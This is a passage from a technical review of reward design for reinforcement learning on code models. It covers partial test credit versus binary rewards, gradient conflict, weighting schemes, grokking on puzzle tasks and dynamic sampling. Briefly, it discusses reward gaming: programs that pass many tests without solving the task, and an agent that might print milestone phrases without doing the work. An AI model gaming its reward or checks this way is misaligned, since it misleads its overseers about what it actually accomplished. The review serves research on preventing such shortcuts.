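Weighting the tests made no real difference. Li and colleagues had to guess at Xiaomi's exact weights, so this isn't a faithful test of *MiMo*'s reward. The two-stage run avoided the drop in pass@16 but ended less than one test problem ahead of the binary run. (A similar warm-up did work on the synthetic problems of another project, DELTA.)

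### Where the added signal went

In practice, the test pass rate took many intermediate values, so a lack of distinct scores can't explain these results. Li and colleagues asked whether the updates from all-fail groups made a correct program more likely.

To find out, they took an early checkpoint from a GRPO run with the test pass rate and collected 392 problems on which all 16 rollouts had failed. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a reference program $y^*$ that passed every test. They made one small update from the failed rollouts and measured the change in the log-probability of the reference:

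$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\sum_i \hat A_i\, s_i, \qquad \Delta = \log\pi_{\theta'}(y^*) - \log\pi_\theta(y^*).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(y^*)$ is the probability that the model writes $y^*$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. As before, $s_i$ is the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability. The reference was used only for measurement, not for training.

For most problems, $\Delta$ was close to zero. To check that the method could detect progress, Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the reference to each group and gave it a reward of 1. The reference then became noticeably more likely, whether the other rewards were binary or based on the test pass rate.

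Li and colleagues also repeated the measurement with one rollout at a time. In many groups, some rollouts made the reference more likely and others made it less likely, and these effects largely cancelled. They call this a gradient conflict within the group.

To explain the conflict, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the reference. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to pass many tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

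In one of their examples, the task is to turn a grid of whole numbers into a second grid in which each entry is the product of all the *other* numbers, modulo 12345. One rollout multiplied all the numbers into an enormous integer, then divided it by each number in turn. The arithmetic is correct but too slow on large grids. The program still passed 84% of the tests, so it received a high advantage. Reducing the product modulo 12345 at each step would keep it small, but then the division would not work for every number, because 12345 is not prime. The usual solution avoids division by combining the products of the numbers before and after each entry. Another rollout had a logical error and passed fewer tests, but Li and colleagues considered it closer to a correct solution. The update made the slow program more likely and the flawed one less likely.

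### How well the diagnosis holds up

The near-zero change in the whole group is more informative than the conflict between rollouts. For a small step,

$$\Delta \approx \eta\sum_i \hat A_i\,(s_i\cdot s^*),$$

where $s^*$ is the gradient for the reference program and the dot product measures how far making rollout $i$ more likely also makes the reference more likely. Rollouts for the same problem have much in common, so suppose that all these products are positive. Then every rollout with a positive advantage makes the reference more likely and every rollout with a negative one makes it less likely. GRPO's advantages always include both signs unless they are all zero, so effects in both directions would appear even if the test pass rate ranked the programs perfectly.

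Advantages also add up to zero, so the total would be zero if all the rollouts overlapped equally with the reference. It is positive only if the higher-scoring programs overlap more than the lower-scoring ones do. Li and colleagues' result suggests that, on average, they didn't overlap much more, which supports the claim that the test pass rate is a poor guide here.

But a problem can have many correct programs, and $\Delta$ tracks only one of them, written by a different model. An update could raise the success rate $p$ by making other solutions more likely without changing the likelihood of the reference. The check with the added solution doesn't address this, because a rewritten copy of the reference is bound to resemble it.

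Measuring a single update might also miss slower progress. A model could learn to handle the ordinary inputs first and the difficult ones later, making small gains toward a complete solution over hundreds of updates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that several updates may have effects that one doesn't show. The agreement between the two runs on the training problems is stronger evidence on this point because it comes after all 768 updates.

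The judge model's labels are the weakest part of the diagnosis. The judge compares each program with only one reference, so it labels a program harmful if it uses a different but valid algorithm and has one small bug. Li and colleagues don't report whether the programs labelled helpful also made the reference more likely, although they had both measurements for the same rollouts.

They did test how much the labels depended on the judge and its instructions:

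| Judge and instructions | Best harmful program beats best helpful one | Harmful program gains while helpful one loses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 36.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, test pass rate hidden | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter definition of harmful | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, original | 28.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, stricter definition of harmful | 36.0% | 21.5% |

57.4% is therefore the highest of a wide range. A group of 16 also counts as having a conflict if just one harmful program gains and one helpful program loses. Suppose a group has four helpful and four harmful programs, and the test pass rate puts each on the correct side of the group's mean 80% of the time. If these errors are independent, 35% of such groups would still have a conflict.

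The other measure is steadier, at 29–37% across all the versions tested. If the test pass rate were unrelated to the labels, and helpful and harmful programs were equally common, the best harmful program would win nearly half the time. The test pass rate therefore seems to give some information, but not much, about which program is closer to the reference.

The diagnosis also doesn't explain why pass@16 fell. An all-fail group has no effect under the binary reward, so if its effect under partial credit is close to zero, the two rewards should do about equally well. The harm may instead come from groups that already contain a success, which the probe didn't cover. Suppose one of 16 programs passes every test, five pass 80% of them and ten pass none. Under the binary reward, the correct program has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. Under the test pass rate, the correct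 program gets only +1.69, and the five programs at 80% get +1.20 each. Training reinforces five wrong programs along with the correct one, on a problem where the binary reward already gave a usable signal.

Li and colleagues used the same training settings for every reward. This isolates the effect of the reward, but partial credit might do better with different settings, such as another learning rate. They also note that their results come only from Python contest problems and may not hold for agents that work on larger software projects.

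### Mistral's result

Mistral had reported a similar outcome a year earlier in *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on its first reasoning models. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with each reward. Its trainer discards zero-advantage groups, and it discarded a third as much data when the reward was the test pass rate. This made training faster, but final accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, was 2% lower, and the model's answers grew longer more slowly.

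Mistral's trainer scales advantages across a large batch instead of within each group. This and the RLOO result make it unlikely that GRPO's per-group scaling is the main reason partial credit disappoints.

*Magistral* suggests that partial rewards may send a "false signal" to wrong answers and depend too much on minor differences between programs. The slower growth in answer length may also be part of the explanation. In a separate analysis of one of its models, Mistral found that the reward rose roughly with the logarithm of answer length. A program that passes most of the tests may take less reasoning than one that passes all of them, so partial credit could weaken the incentive for longer reasoning. This is a guess, and the shorter answers could equally be a symptom of weaker learning.

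The comparison is not quite fair to partial credit, because both runs made the same number of updates but the binary run had to sample more rollouts to fill its batches with usable groups. With the same number of rollouts, the partial-credit run could have made more updates. *Magistral* doesn't report whether the extra updates would have closed the gap.

### Results in favour of partial credit

Xiaomi used its difficulty-based reward to train the final *MiMo* model, after comparing the strict and soft schemes with training that used neither. The report plots the curves for this comparison but doesn't state the final scores or discuss the size of any gain. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 from 52.3% to 57.8%, but that training also included 100,000 mathematics problems and several other changes to GRPO, so the reward's share of the gain is unknown.

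Fu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 separately with a binary reward, with their linear credit for tests passed before the first failure, and with the squared version of that credit, keeping everything else the same. The table shows accuracy on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, both for a single attempt and for an agent that revises its program over up to 16 rounds.

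| Training | v5, one attempt | v6, one attempt | v5, with revisions | v6, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Binary reward | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

With one attempt per problem, the squared reward beat the binary one by about six points on both sets, which is ten or eleven of the roughly 170 problems in each. This lead is much larger than any difference in the study by Li and colleagues. Fu and colleagues averaged every figure over 16 evaluation runs.

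Partial credit was compared with a weak baseline, though. Training with the binary reward improved the original model by only 1.6 points on one set and 0.2 on the other, and with revisions it made the model slightly worse.

The training data may explain why. Nearly half of the 8,692 prompts asked the model to revise an earlier program, and 91% of those earlier programs were wrong. Some of these prompts named a test that the program had failed, while others only asked the model to check its work. Fu and colleagues say that corrections rarely succeeded on the second kind, so they left out many of those prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt, a binary reward would probably have produced many all-fail groups.

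Revision prompts are not essential to the gain from partial credit. Training with the squared reward on only the 4,500 original problems gave 67.0% and 58.0%, higher than the binary reward achieved with the full set of prompts. Fu and colleagues don't report a binary run on the original problems alone, which would have been the closest comparison with Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Early gains and final results

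Part of the disagreement may come from differences in training length. Li and colleagues also saw partial credit ahead at first, but its lead disappeared with further training. Each of their runs had 768 updates of 1,024 rollouts, or about 786,000 rollouts. One pass through Fu and colleagues' prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, produces about 70,000. Unless Fu and colleagues made more than eleven passes, they trained on fewer rollouts than Li and colleagues did.

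*Magistral* fits this pattern even though its runs lasted only 250 steps, because its batches are large. The smallest batch Mistral reports for training its released models has about 2,000 answers. If the comparison used batches of that size, each run trained on about 500,000 answers.

On this account, partial credit helps a model reach its limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit. A project limited to a short run would still benefit. The account is untested, since these experiments also differ in their models, problems and prompts. Training Fu and colleagues' binary version for much longer would be a good test. If it caught up with the partial-credit version, partial credit would have only saved training time.

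The scoring rule may also matter. Fu and colleagues use a rule under which a program can't make up for an early failure by passing many later tests, but they didn't compare it with the ordinary test pass rate. The linear version already accounts for about four of the six points, so squaring is not the main reason for their result. The slow program in the grid example would still score 0.84 under the linear rule and 0.71 under the squared one if its time-outs all came at the end.

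### When most of the tests are easy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Binary* that training with the plain test pass rate as the reward can give worse results than training with the binary reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems, partial credit greatly reduced the number of zero-advantage groups but did not improve the final result.

They attribute this to the mix of tests. In TACO, a large collection of programming problems, Qwen3-8B's programs passed most tests easily before training. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed them. The imbalance grew during training as tests of medium difficulty became easy too. Wang and colleagues argue that the easy tests then dominate the baseline because there are so many of them, so a program scores above the baseline mainly by passing more easy tests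 than the other programs do.

An easy test that every program passes doesn't affect the advantages. But if 50 easy tests check the same feature, a small bug in that feature can halve a program's score, while solving the one hard case barely raises it.

Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weights for every group. If $\rho_j$ is the share of the group's programs that pass test $j$, the weight is

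$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta},$$

where $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is roughly the number of tests that are about as easy as test $j$, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Fifty tests with the same pass rate therefore count for about as much as one. The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and $\alpha$ controls how much more.

VeRPO also keeps a separate binary reward for a full pass. In the single-attempt case, the advantage is

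$$A_i = A_i^{\text{full pass}} + \beta A_i^{\text{tests}},$$

with both parts centred on their group means and neither divided by a standard deviation. A small $\beta$ therefore keeps the updates from all-fail groups small, which a small $\lambda$ can't do under ordinary GRPO.

Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points in pass@1 over their baselines. That is the best result across a range of models and test sets, so the typical gain is smaller. Still, it suggests that Li and colleagues' result for one set of weights doesn't rule out other weights. Li and colleagues kept their weights fixed throughout training and didn't add a bonus for a full pass.

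### Fixing issues in real software

The imbalance is worse in software engineering. A model working as an agent on an existing project reads a description of a bug or missing feature, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch. A few hidden tests check the requested change. Most of the others are regression tests, which the project passed before the edits and should still pass afterwards.

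An agent that changes nothing passes all the regression tests. Suppose an issue has five new tests and 95 regression tests, and three agents submit these patches:

| Patch | New tests passed | Regression tests passed | Test pass rate | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Partial fix | 2 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Full fix that breaks something else | 5 of 5 | 85 of 95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

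The only patch that makes the requested change has the lowest test pass rate of the three, lower than that of the unchanged code. An agent that rarely succeeds could therefore learn to leave the code alone.

The scores in the last column come from a method by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*. It treats tests as one test if exactly the same patches pass them, and patches as one patch if they pass exactly the same tests. If $d_g$ is the share of distinct patches that fail test group $g$, the weight of that group is

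$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}.$$

In the example, all three patches pass 85 of the regression tests, so those tests get no weight. One of the three patches fails the other ten regression tests, and one fails the two easier new tests, so $d_g = 1/3$ for each of these test groups. Two of the three fail the remaining new tests, so $d_g = 2/3$ for that group. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Extra copies of the unchanged project would not change these weights, because identical patches count only once.

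Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on issues from R2E-Gym. When the reward was the plain test pass rate, performance collapsed quickly. Weighting the tests by difficulty, with fixed weights, also led to a clear decline. The evaluation of both runs ended at step 50. The trainer used leave-one-out baselines without standard-deviation scaling, so the declines can't be the result of that scaling amplifying gaps between rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute them to the tests, and argue that the penalty for breaking regression tests can discourage agents from making changes.

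Their other versions of partial credit avoided the collapse. One used the harmonic mean of the pass rates on new tests and on regression tests, which is zero if a patch passes none of the new tests. Another adapted VeRPO's weights. A third combined the harmonic mean with credit for intermediate versions of the code, calculated by running the hidden tests on the project as it stood each time the agent stopped to test its own work. CodeLift combines this intermediate credit with its own weights.

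The table gives results on 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 266 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose issues often involve several files.

| Training | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@8 | Pro, pass@1 | Pro, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 50.6% | 12.2% | 35.7% |
| Binary reward | 34.6% | 56.8% | 16.5% | 41.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 34.5% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| VeRPO weights | 34.5% | 55.4% | 19.5% | 42.9% |
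| Harmonic mean, intermediate credit | 35.6% | 58.4% | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| CodeLift | 38.3% | 62.8% | 20.2% | 43.2% |

The harmonic mean fixes the most obvious flaw in partial credit by giving no credit for doing nothing. This was enough to prevent harm, but pass@1 was about the same as with the binary reward. VeRPO's weights helped on Pro but not on Verified.

CodeLift did best on every measure. The last harmonic-mean version also uses intermediate credit, so comparing the two shows how much CodeLift's weights contribute. The weights add 2.8 points to pass@1 on Verified and only 0.8 on Pro.

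The gap between CodeLift and the binary reward is also less certain than the table suggests. Late in training, the binary run's score on Verified moved between 30.4% and 35.0%, so the choice of checkpoint could change the gap by several points. Xu and colleagues' confidence intervals support their result, but they come from resampling the test issues and don't measure variation between training runs. Over the same period, CodeLift's score stayed between 35.8% and 36.2%, above the binary run's best.

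Pass@8 is a better measure than pass@1 of whether partial credit led the model to solve new issues. On Verified, CodeLift's lead over the binary reward grew from 3.7 points at pass@1 to 6.0 at pass@8, the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw on contest problems. On the harder issues in Pro, the lead shrank from 3.6 points to 1.5, or about four issues.

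## When partial credit leads to a first full success

The models in these coding experiments could already solve most of the contest problems some of the time, so partial credit could produce few first successes. A stronger test needs problems that the untrained model always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such problems as part of a collection called DELTA, to test the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a language model more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally. On one family of DELTA puzzles, their model went from solving none to solving nearly all, and partial credit started that improvement.

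### Puzzles about coloured tape

The puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a browser game from 2010 about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, written as a string such as RBRR for red, blue, red, red. The player builds a factory from two kinds of node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the exit and rejects one that leaves the route or circles forever. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen before and wrote new puzzles for it.

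In the HAS family, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR. The family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none at pass@128. If that result is for the test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, though not necessarily zero.

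The standard solution reads the tape from the front and tracks how much of the pattern it has just read. One of the untrained model's failed programs for BRRR follows nearly the right plan. It sets up a state for each matched colour, but rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit, so the factory would accept only tapes that *start* with BRRR, which is the task in an easier DELTA family. The program as printed also leaves out the node types, so it may not have run. After training, the model's program for the same pattern returns to an earlier state when a colour doesn't fit, and keeps reading.

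### Three training runs

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle, without a KL penalty. Only the reward differed between the main runs:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary | No progress |
| Test pass rate | Pass rate rose, then levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no full passes |
| Test pass rate first, then binary | Full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose to nearly 100% |

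The first result is expected from the arithmetic of all-fail groups. Another form of partial credit, scoring each step by how often continuations from it succeed, would not have helped either, because hardly any continuations succeeded.

Partial credit alone also failed. The paper doesn't show what the programs looked like when the pass rate levelled off, but these puzzles have an obvious equivalent of strategy A, the shortcut that passes many tests and never solves the problem. A program that rejects every tape is right about every test tape that lacks the pattern. One that accepts only tapes starting with the pattern is also right about the few that start with it. A model could earn much of the available credit this way without writing a correct program.

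For the third run, Sun and colleagues took a checkpoint trained with the test pass rate as the reward and continued training it with the binary reward. The final model reached a 100% full-pass rate on the family.

### What the warm-up changed

The warm-up raised the success rate only enough to give binary training some successes to reinforce, and the model was still not good at the puzzles. The success rate it reached is unclear, because the paper reports full passes under the pass-rate reward as below 0.01% in one sentence and below 1% in another. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.01% would give about one success every 13 steps, while 0.5% would give about four per step.

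Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise *grokking*. The term originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later, suddenly begin to handle new ones. In DELTA, the training score itself jumps, which Sun and colleagues interpret as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy.

A long flat stretch followed by a jump doesn't require a sudden discovery, however. Suppose that all the puzzles share one success rate $p$, and that training adjusts a single number $x$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. While $p$ is small, the chance that a group contains a success is proportional to $p$, and each such group moves $x$ by about the same amount. A small change in $x$ changes $p$ by an amount proportional to $p$. Together these give

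$$\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - c\,p_0\,t},$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate at the start of binary training, $t$ counts steps and $c$ is a constant. The formula breaks down as $p$ gets large, but until then the total wait is about $1/(c\,p_0)$ steps, and half of that passes before $p$ has even doubled. If $p_0$ is 0.1% and the wait is 500 steps, $p$ is 0.2% at step 250 and 1% at step 450, and it climbs most of the rest in the last 50 steps. That looks much like the reported curve.

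In this model the wait is inversely proportional to the starting success rate. Without a warm-up, a run that starts at 0.01% would need 5,000 steps instead of 500. Sun and colleagues needed about three days on 16 H100 graphics processors for 1,000 steps, so 5,000 would take about 15 days, probably longer than they would have waited. The run with only the binary reward may have been learning too slowly to show progress, rather than stuck. These starting rates are made up, and a real network has far more than one adjustable number, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

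### Why the reward has to change back

While full passes are very rare, training on the test pass rate mostly improves the scores of failed programs. Once the model has learned what it can from the easy tests, the same reward favours programs that pass only those tests. The binary reward removes this incentive because a program that fails any test, such as a factory that rejects every robot, gets no reward.

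A warm-up could still end too late, since the switch doesn't undo habits the model has already learned. In DELTA, enough of the model's programs were evidently still close to correct at the switch.

### Attempts to shorten the wait

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the jump happen earlier. One was experience replay, in which the trainer saved correct answers. When a puzzle came up again, the trainer added up to three of its most recent correct answers to the new group, so a group that would have been all-fail contained a success. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach near-perfect scores than it did without replay. The researchers suspect this slowdown happened because the saved answers were off-policy, meaning that an earlier version of the model wrote them. Replay also can't supply the first correct answer to a puzzle.

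The other addition, tested together with replay, was to show the model its mistakes. When the model finished an answer, the trainer replaced the end-of-text marker with feedback, such as the failed tests, and let the model continue. Doing this once per answer made the jump happen even earlier, but training became less stable. The model often stuck to its wrong solution despite the feedback.

They also tried to replace the warm-up with a curriculum, in which the model first trains on easier puzzles. It began with 350 puzzles from three basic families and then moved on to one of two intermediate families before attempting HAS:

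| Intermediate family | Example | Training puzzles | Result on HAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGEX | Accept repeats of RBR, optionally followed by B | 560 | Near-complete mastery |
| COMPR | Read the tape as a binary number and accept 13 or more | 535 | Low pass rates |

REGEX and COMPR were about equally hard for the models that Sun and colleagues tested, but REGEX, like HAS, involves matching patterns of colours, while COMPR involves comparing numbers. The right kind of practice therefore had the same effect as partial credit, without any credit for failed answers on HAS. Prakash and Buvanesh, who studied a graph-search task with zero rewards, likewise recommend adding easier instances of the task. The drawback of a curriculum is that somebody has to find or write a suitable family, whereas the tests for a warm-up already exist.

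### A family that stayed out of reach

The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder family in which the factory must put given colours, such as BR, at the front of the tape. The test pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never achieved a full pass. Sun and colleagues conclude that success depends on the model's capacity and the family's difficulty.

The way the tests grade partial solutions may also have contributed. A painter can add colours only at the end, so the factory has to paint a marker colour followed by BR, move the original colours one by one from the front to the back until the marker reaches the front, and then remove the marker. A program that gets halfway through this plan leaves the wrong tape in nearly every case. The simplest attempt, which paints BR at the end and stops, is correct only if the original tape is empty or contains only repeats of BR.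 Working out the marker but not the loop would therefore add little to a model's score. In HAS, however, a factory that handles some tapes wrongly can still be right about many others.

### Other models and other tasks

The same long plateau followed by a jump appeared when Sun and colleagues trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, on HAS. It also appeared with the 4-billion-parameter model on REGEX, where performance later collapsed because training continued well past the jump.

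A third replication used BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. The training set had 6,000 problems in six related families, with features such as rotating boxes and gravity. The share of full passes stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. This run used the binary reward from the start because the untrained model already solved some of the basic problems. It shows that a jump can happen without partial credit, as the simple model above would predict, but it doesn't show whether partial credit would have helped. For Nemotron-14B, the paper doesn't state whether training began with a warm-up.

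A separate comparison on REGEX did isolate the effect of the warm-up when success was rare but not absent. After 100 steps with the test pass rate as the reward, the model improved faster and more steadily under the binary reward than it did without the warm-up, when it improved slowly and sometimes got worse.

These results don't establish how reliably the method works, because the published settings list a single random seed and the timing of a rare first success depends heavily on luck. A change from zero to 100% is too large to be noise, but noise could explain a jump that comes 100 steps earlier with replay.

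### Milestones for machine-learning agents

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The model writes a program that loads a dataset, trains a predictor on it and saves predictions for a test set. A small model's programs often crash long before they save any predictions. If only the final predictions earn a score, a program that saves good predictions in the wrong place gets the same score as one that can't open the data.

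To tell them apart, a second copy of the original model, which receives no training, inserts print statements into each program before it runs. They announce seven milestones: libraries imported, data loaded, model defined, training loss reported, model trained, test loss reported and test labels predicted. A program then searches the output for these phrases and adds 0.1 for each one it finds:

| Program | Reward |
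|---|---|
| Fails to import its libraries | −10 |
| Imports libraries and loads data, then crashes | −9.8 |
| Reaches all seven milestones but produces no valid predictions | −9.3 |
| Produces valid predictions | The competition's own score, usually between −1 and 1 |

The large gap between failures and valid programs protects against strategy A. All seven milestones together are worth 0.7, about as much as a rise of seven percentage points in the share of valid programs. An agent can therefore gain little by perfecting programs that reach every milestone and then fail. (The gap isn't guaranteed. One competition uses an error measure on which the untrained model scored 11.48. Since lower is better there, the reward would be −11.48, less than for a complete failure.)

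Yang and colleagues had the separate copy insert the print statements so that the agent would have no incentive to print the phrases without doing the work. An agent might still learn the phrases, because half of the prompts ask it to improve an earlier program and show it that program's output. It could then print them itself, and the search would find them because it covers the program's output. Yang and colleagues report no such case.

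Yang and colleagues compared training with and without milestones on three tasks. With milestones, the average competition score rose faster and settled sooner. On a task of identifying plant diseases from photographs, one run without milestones never produced a valid program, and they saw such failures more often without them.

With their complete method, the best of 128 programs from the trained model beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that was not trained on the tasks, by an average of 22% across 12 tasks. But the method also gives more weight to programs that take longer to run and prompts the agent to revise earlier solutions, so the three-task comparison is better evidence for the effect of milestones.

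This is a less direct test of all-fail groups than DELTA for two reasons. First, Yang and colleagues used PPO, whose baseline comes from a second network rather than a group's mean. Equal rewards therefore don't automatically give zero advantages, although the advantages come close to zero once that network has learned to predict −10. Second, they included only tasks on which the untrained model had produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts. If one attempt in 128 succeeds on average, a training batch of 128 contains at least one success 63% of the time, so most runs had successes to learn from even without milestones.

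### What these successes have in common

In both projects, a correct solution has to include the steps that earn partial credit. A program must load the data before it can make predictions, and a factory that can't follow the pattern at all can't find BRRR in the middle of a tape. By contrast, the slow grid program in the experiments by Li and colleagues passed 84% of its tests with a method that would have to be replaced.

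Crediting necessary steps does not always lead to full success, though. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions in the same response, such as starting it with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the binary reward led it to learn both. In other cases with the same imbalance, the model learned both quickly under partial credit and failed under the binary reward. Because partial credit can help or hurt, there is a reason to use it only until successes begin to appear.

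Both projects limit partial credit in this way. DELTA switches the reward for the whole run at one point in training. The milestone reward switches separately for each program, since a program with valid predictions gets only its competition score.

They also concentrate on one kind of problem at a time. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each competition. The 742 HAS puzzles differ only in the pattern, so a correct program for one is most of a solution to the others. The model wrote about 346,000 programs during the 450 steps before the jump, and any correct one could raise the success rate on the whole family.

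Li and colleagues also switched from the test pass rate to the binary reward and gained nothing, so a missing switch can't explain the difference in outcomes. The most likely explanation, which no experiment has tested, is the mixture of problems. Their training problems came from LeetCode and LiveCodeBench and require many different algorithms. In the 512 updates after the switch, each problem came up about nine times, and the model generated about 150 programs for it in total. If the warm-up had raised the success rate on a problem to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success among those programs would have been about 14%, and that success would have taught the model little about the other problems.

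There was also less to gain from partial credit, because most problems didn't need a warm-up. The model trained with only the binary reward solved 77% of the training problems at least once. On the others, the test pass rate was often higher for programs that were no closer to a solution, so the first condition was probably at least partly unmet too.

DELTA allows a direct test because it includes five families of contest problems, each with about 500 problems that share one algorithm. If a two-stage run succeeded on one of these families and failed on a mixture of unrelated contest problems, the mixture would probably be the cause of the failure. However, Sun and colleagues report training runs only on *Manufactoria* and BouncingSim.

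## Choosing the problems: dynamic sampling, difficulty filters and easier tasks

Partial credit is meant to get a training signal from an all-fail group. Another option is to keep the binary reward and change which problems the model trains on. A trainer can discard groups that have no effect and sample others, skip problems that look too hard or too easy, or add easier ones. Discarding and skipping mainly affect how much compute training takes, but in one experiment, adding easier problems led a model to solve a task on which it had never received a reward.

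### Sampling until the batch is full

Dynamic sampling comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One update runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of problems from the training set and sample $G$ rollouts for each.
2. Check every rollout.
3. Discard the groups in which all rollouts are correct or all are incorrect, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than $N$ groups, go back to step 1 and draw more problems.
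5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The *DAPO* run used groups of 16 and batches of 512 groups. If every problem had the same success rate $p$, the trainer would have to sample an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

groups for each one it could use. With $G=16$, this gives:

| Success rate $p$ | Usable groups | Groups sampled per usable group | Rollouts per usable group |
|---|---|---|---|
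| 0.5 | almost 100% | 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 | 1,008 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 | about 10,000 |

At $p=0.0001$, a batch of 512 usable groups would take about five million rollouts. If the model never succeeded on any problem, the loop would run forever unless the trainer set a limit.

Real training sets also contain easier problems, so the trainer fills the batch mostly with those. The total number of rollouts needed depends on the share of all groups that are usable. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, note that if 80% of groups have zero advantages, dynamic sampling needs about five times as many rollouts. Late in their training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of usable groups had fallen to about 20%.

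Dynamic sampling tends to need more rollouts as training goes on. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on the MATH collection, with groups of eight, in which the share of zero-advantage groups rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% near the end. Dynamic sampling would have needed 2.2 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO at the start and 2.6 times as many at the end. The share often rises because the model improves and solves more problems on every attempt. The number of such problems kept growing in the *DAPO* run, and the paper presents dynamic sampling mainly as a response to them.

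### Why discarding groups doesn't turn the update

A discarded group would have contributed zero to the update anyway. Leaving it out makes the average update larger but doesn't change its direction.

To see this, let $d_x$ be the probability of drawing problem $x$, and $u_x$ the probability that its group is usable. Let $g_x$ be the problem's average gradient with the zero-advantage groups counted as zeros, and $\bar u$ the share of usable groups over the whole training set. Problem $x$ then makes up a share $d_x u_x/\bar u$ of the filtered batch, and its usable groups have an average gradient of $g_x/u_x$. Its contribution is

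$$\frac{d_x u_x}{\bar u}\cdot\frac{g_x}{u_x} = \frac{d_x\, g_x}{\bar u}.$$

The factor $u_x$ cancels, and all problems share the remaining factor $1/\bar u$.

For example, suppose half of the problems have $p=0.01$ and half have $p=0.5$. With groups of 16, the hard problems supply only 13% of the usable groups, but the gradients of those groups are 6.7 times as large as the average over all hard-problem groups, so the hard problems have a weight of $0.13 \times 6.7 = 0.87$. The other problems supply 87% of the usable groups, with gradients of about their average size, so their weight is also 0.87. Filtering therefore raises the weight of both halves by the same factor, from 0.5 to 0.87.

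*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. Those problems do fill most of the batch, but they also supply most of the usable groups in plain GRPO, where all-fail groups take up space but have no effect.

The common factor $1/\bar u$ works like a higher learning rate, but AdamW, the optimiser in the *DAPO* run, largely cancels it by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. The remaining effect is a less noisy update. If 20% of groups are usable, a plain batch of 512 contains about 102 of them, while a filtered batch contains 512, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.2. A plain GRPO batch of 2,560 groups would give the same reduction, so dynamic sampling in effect enlarges the batch when usable groups become scarce.

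### An apparent bias against failed answers

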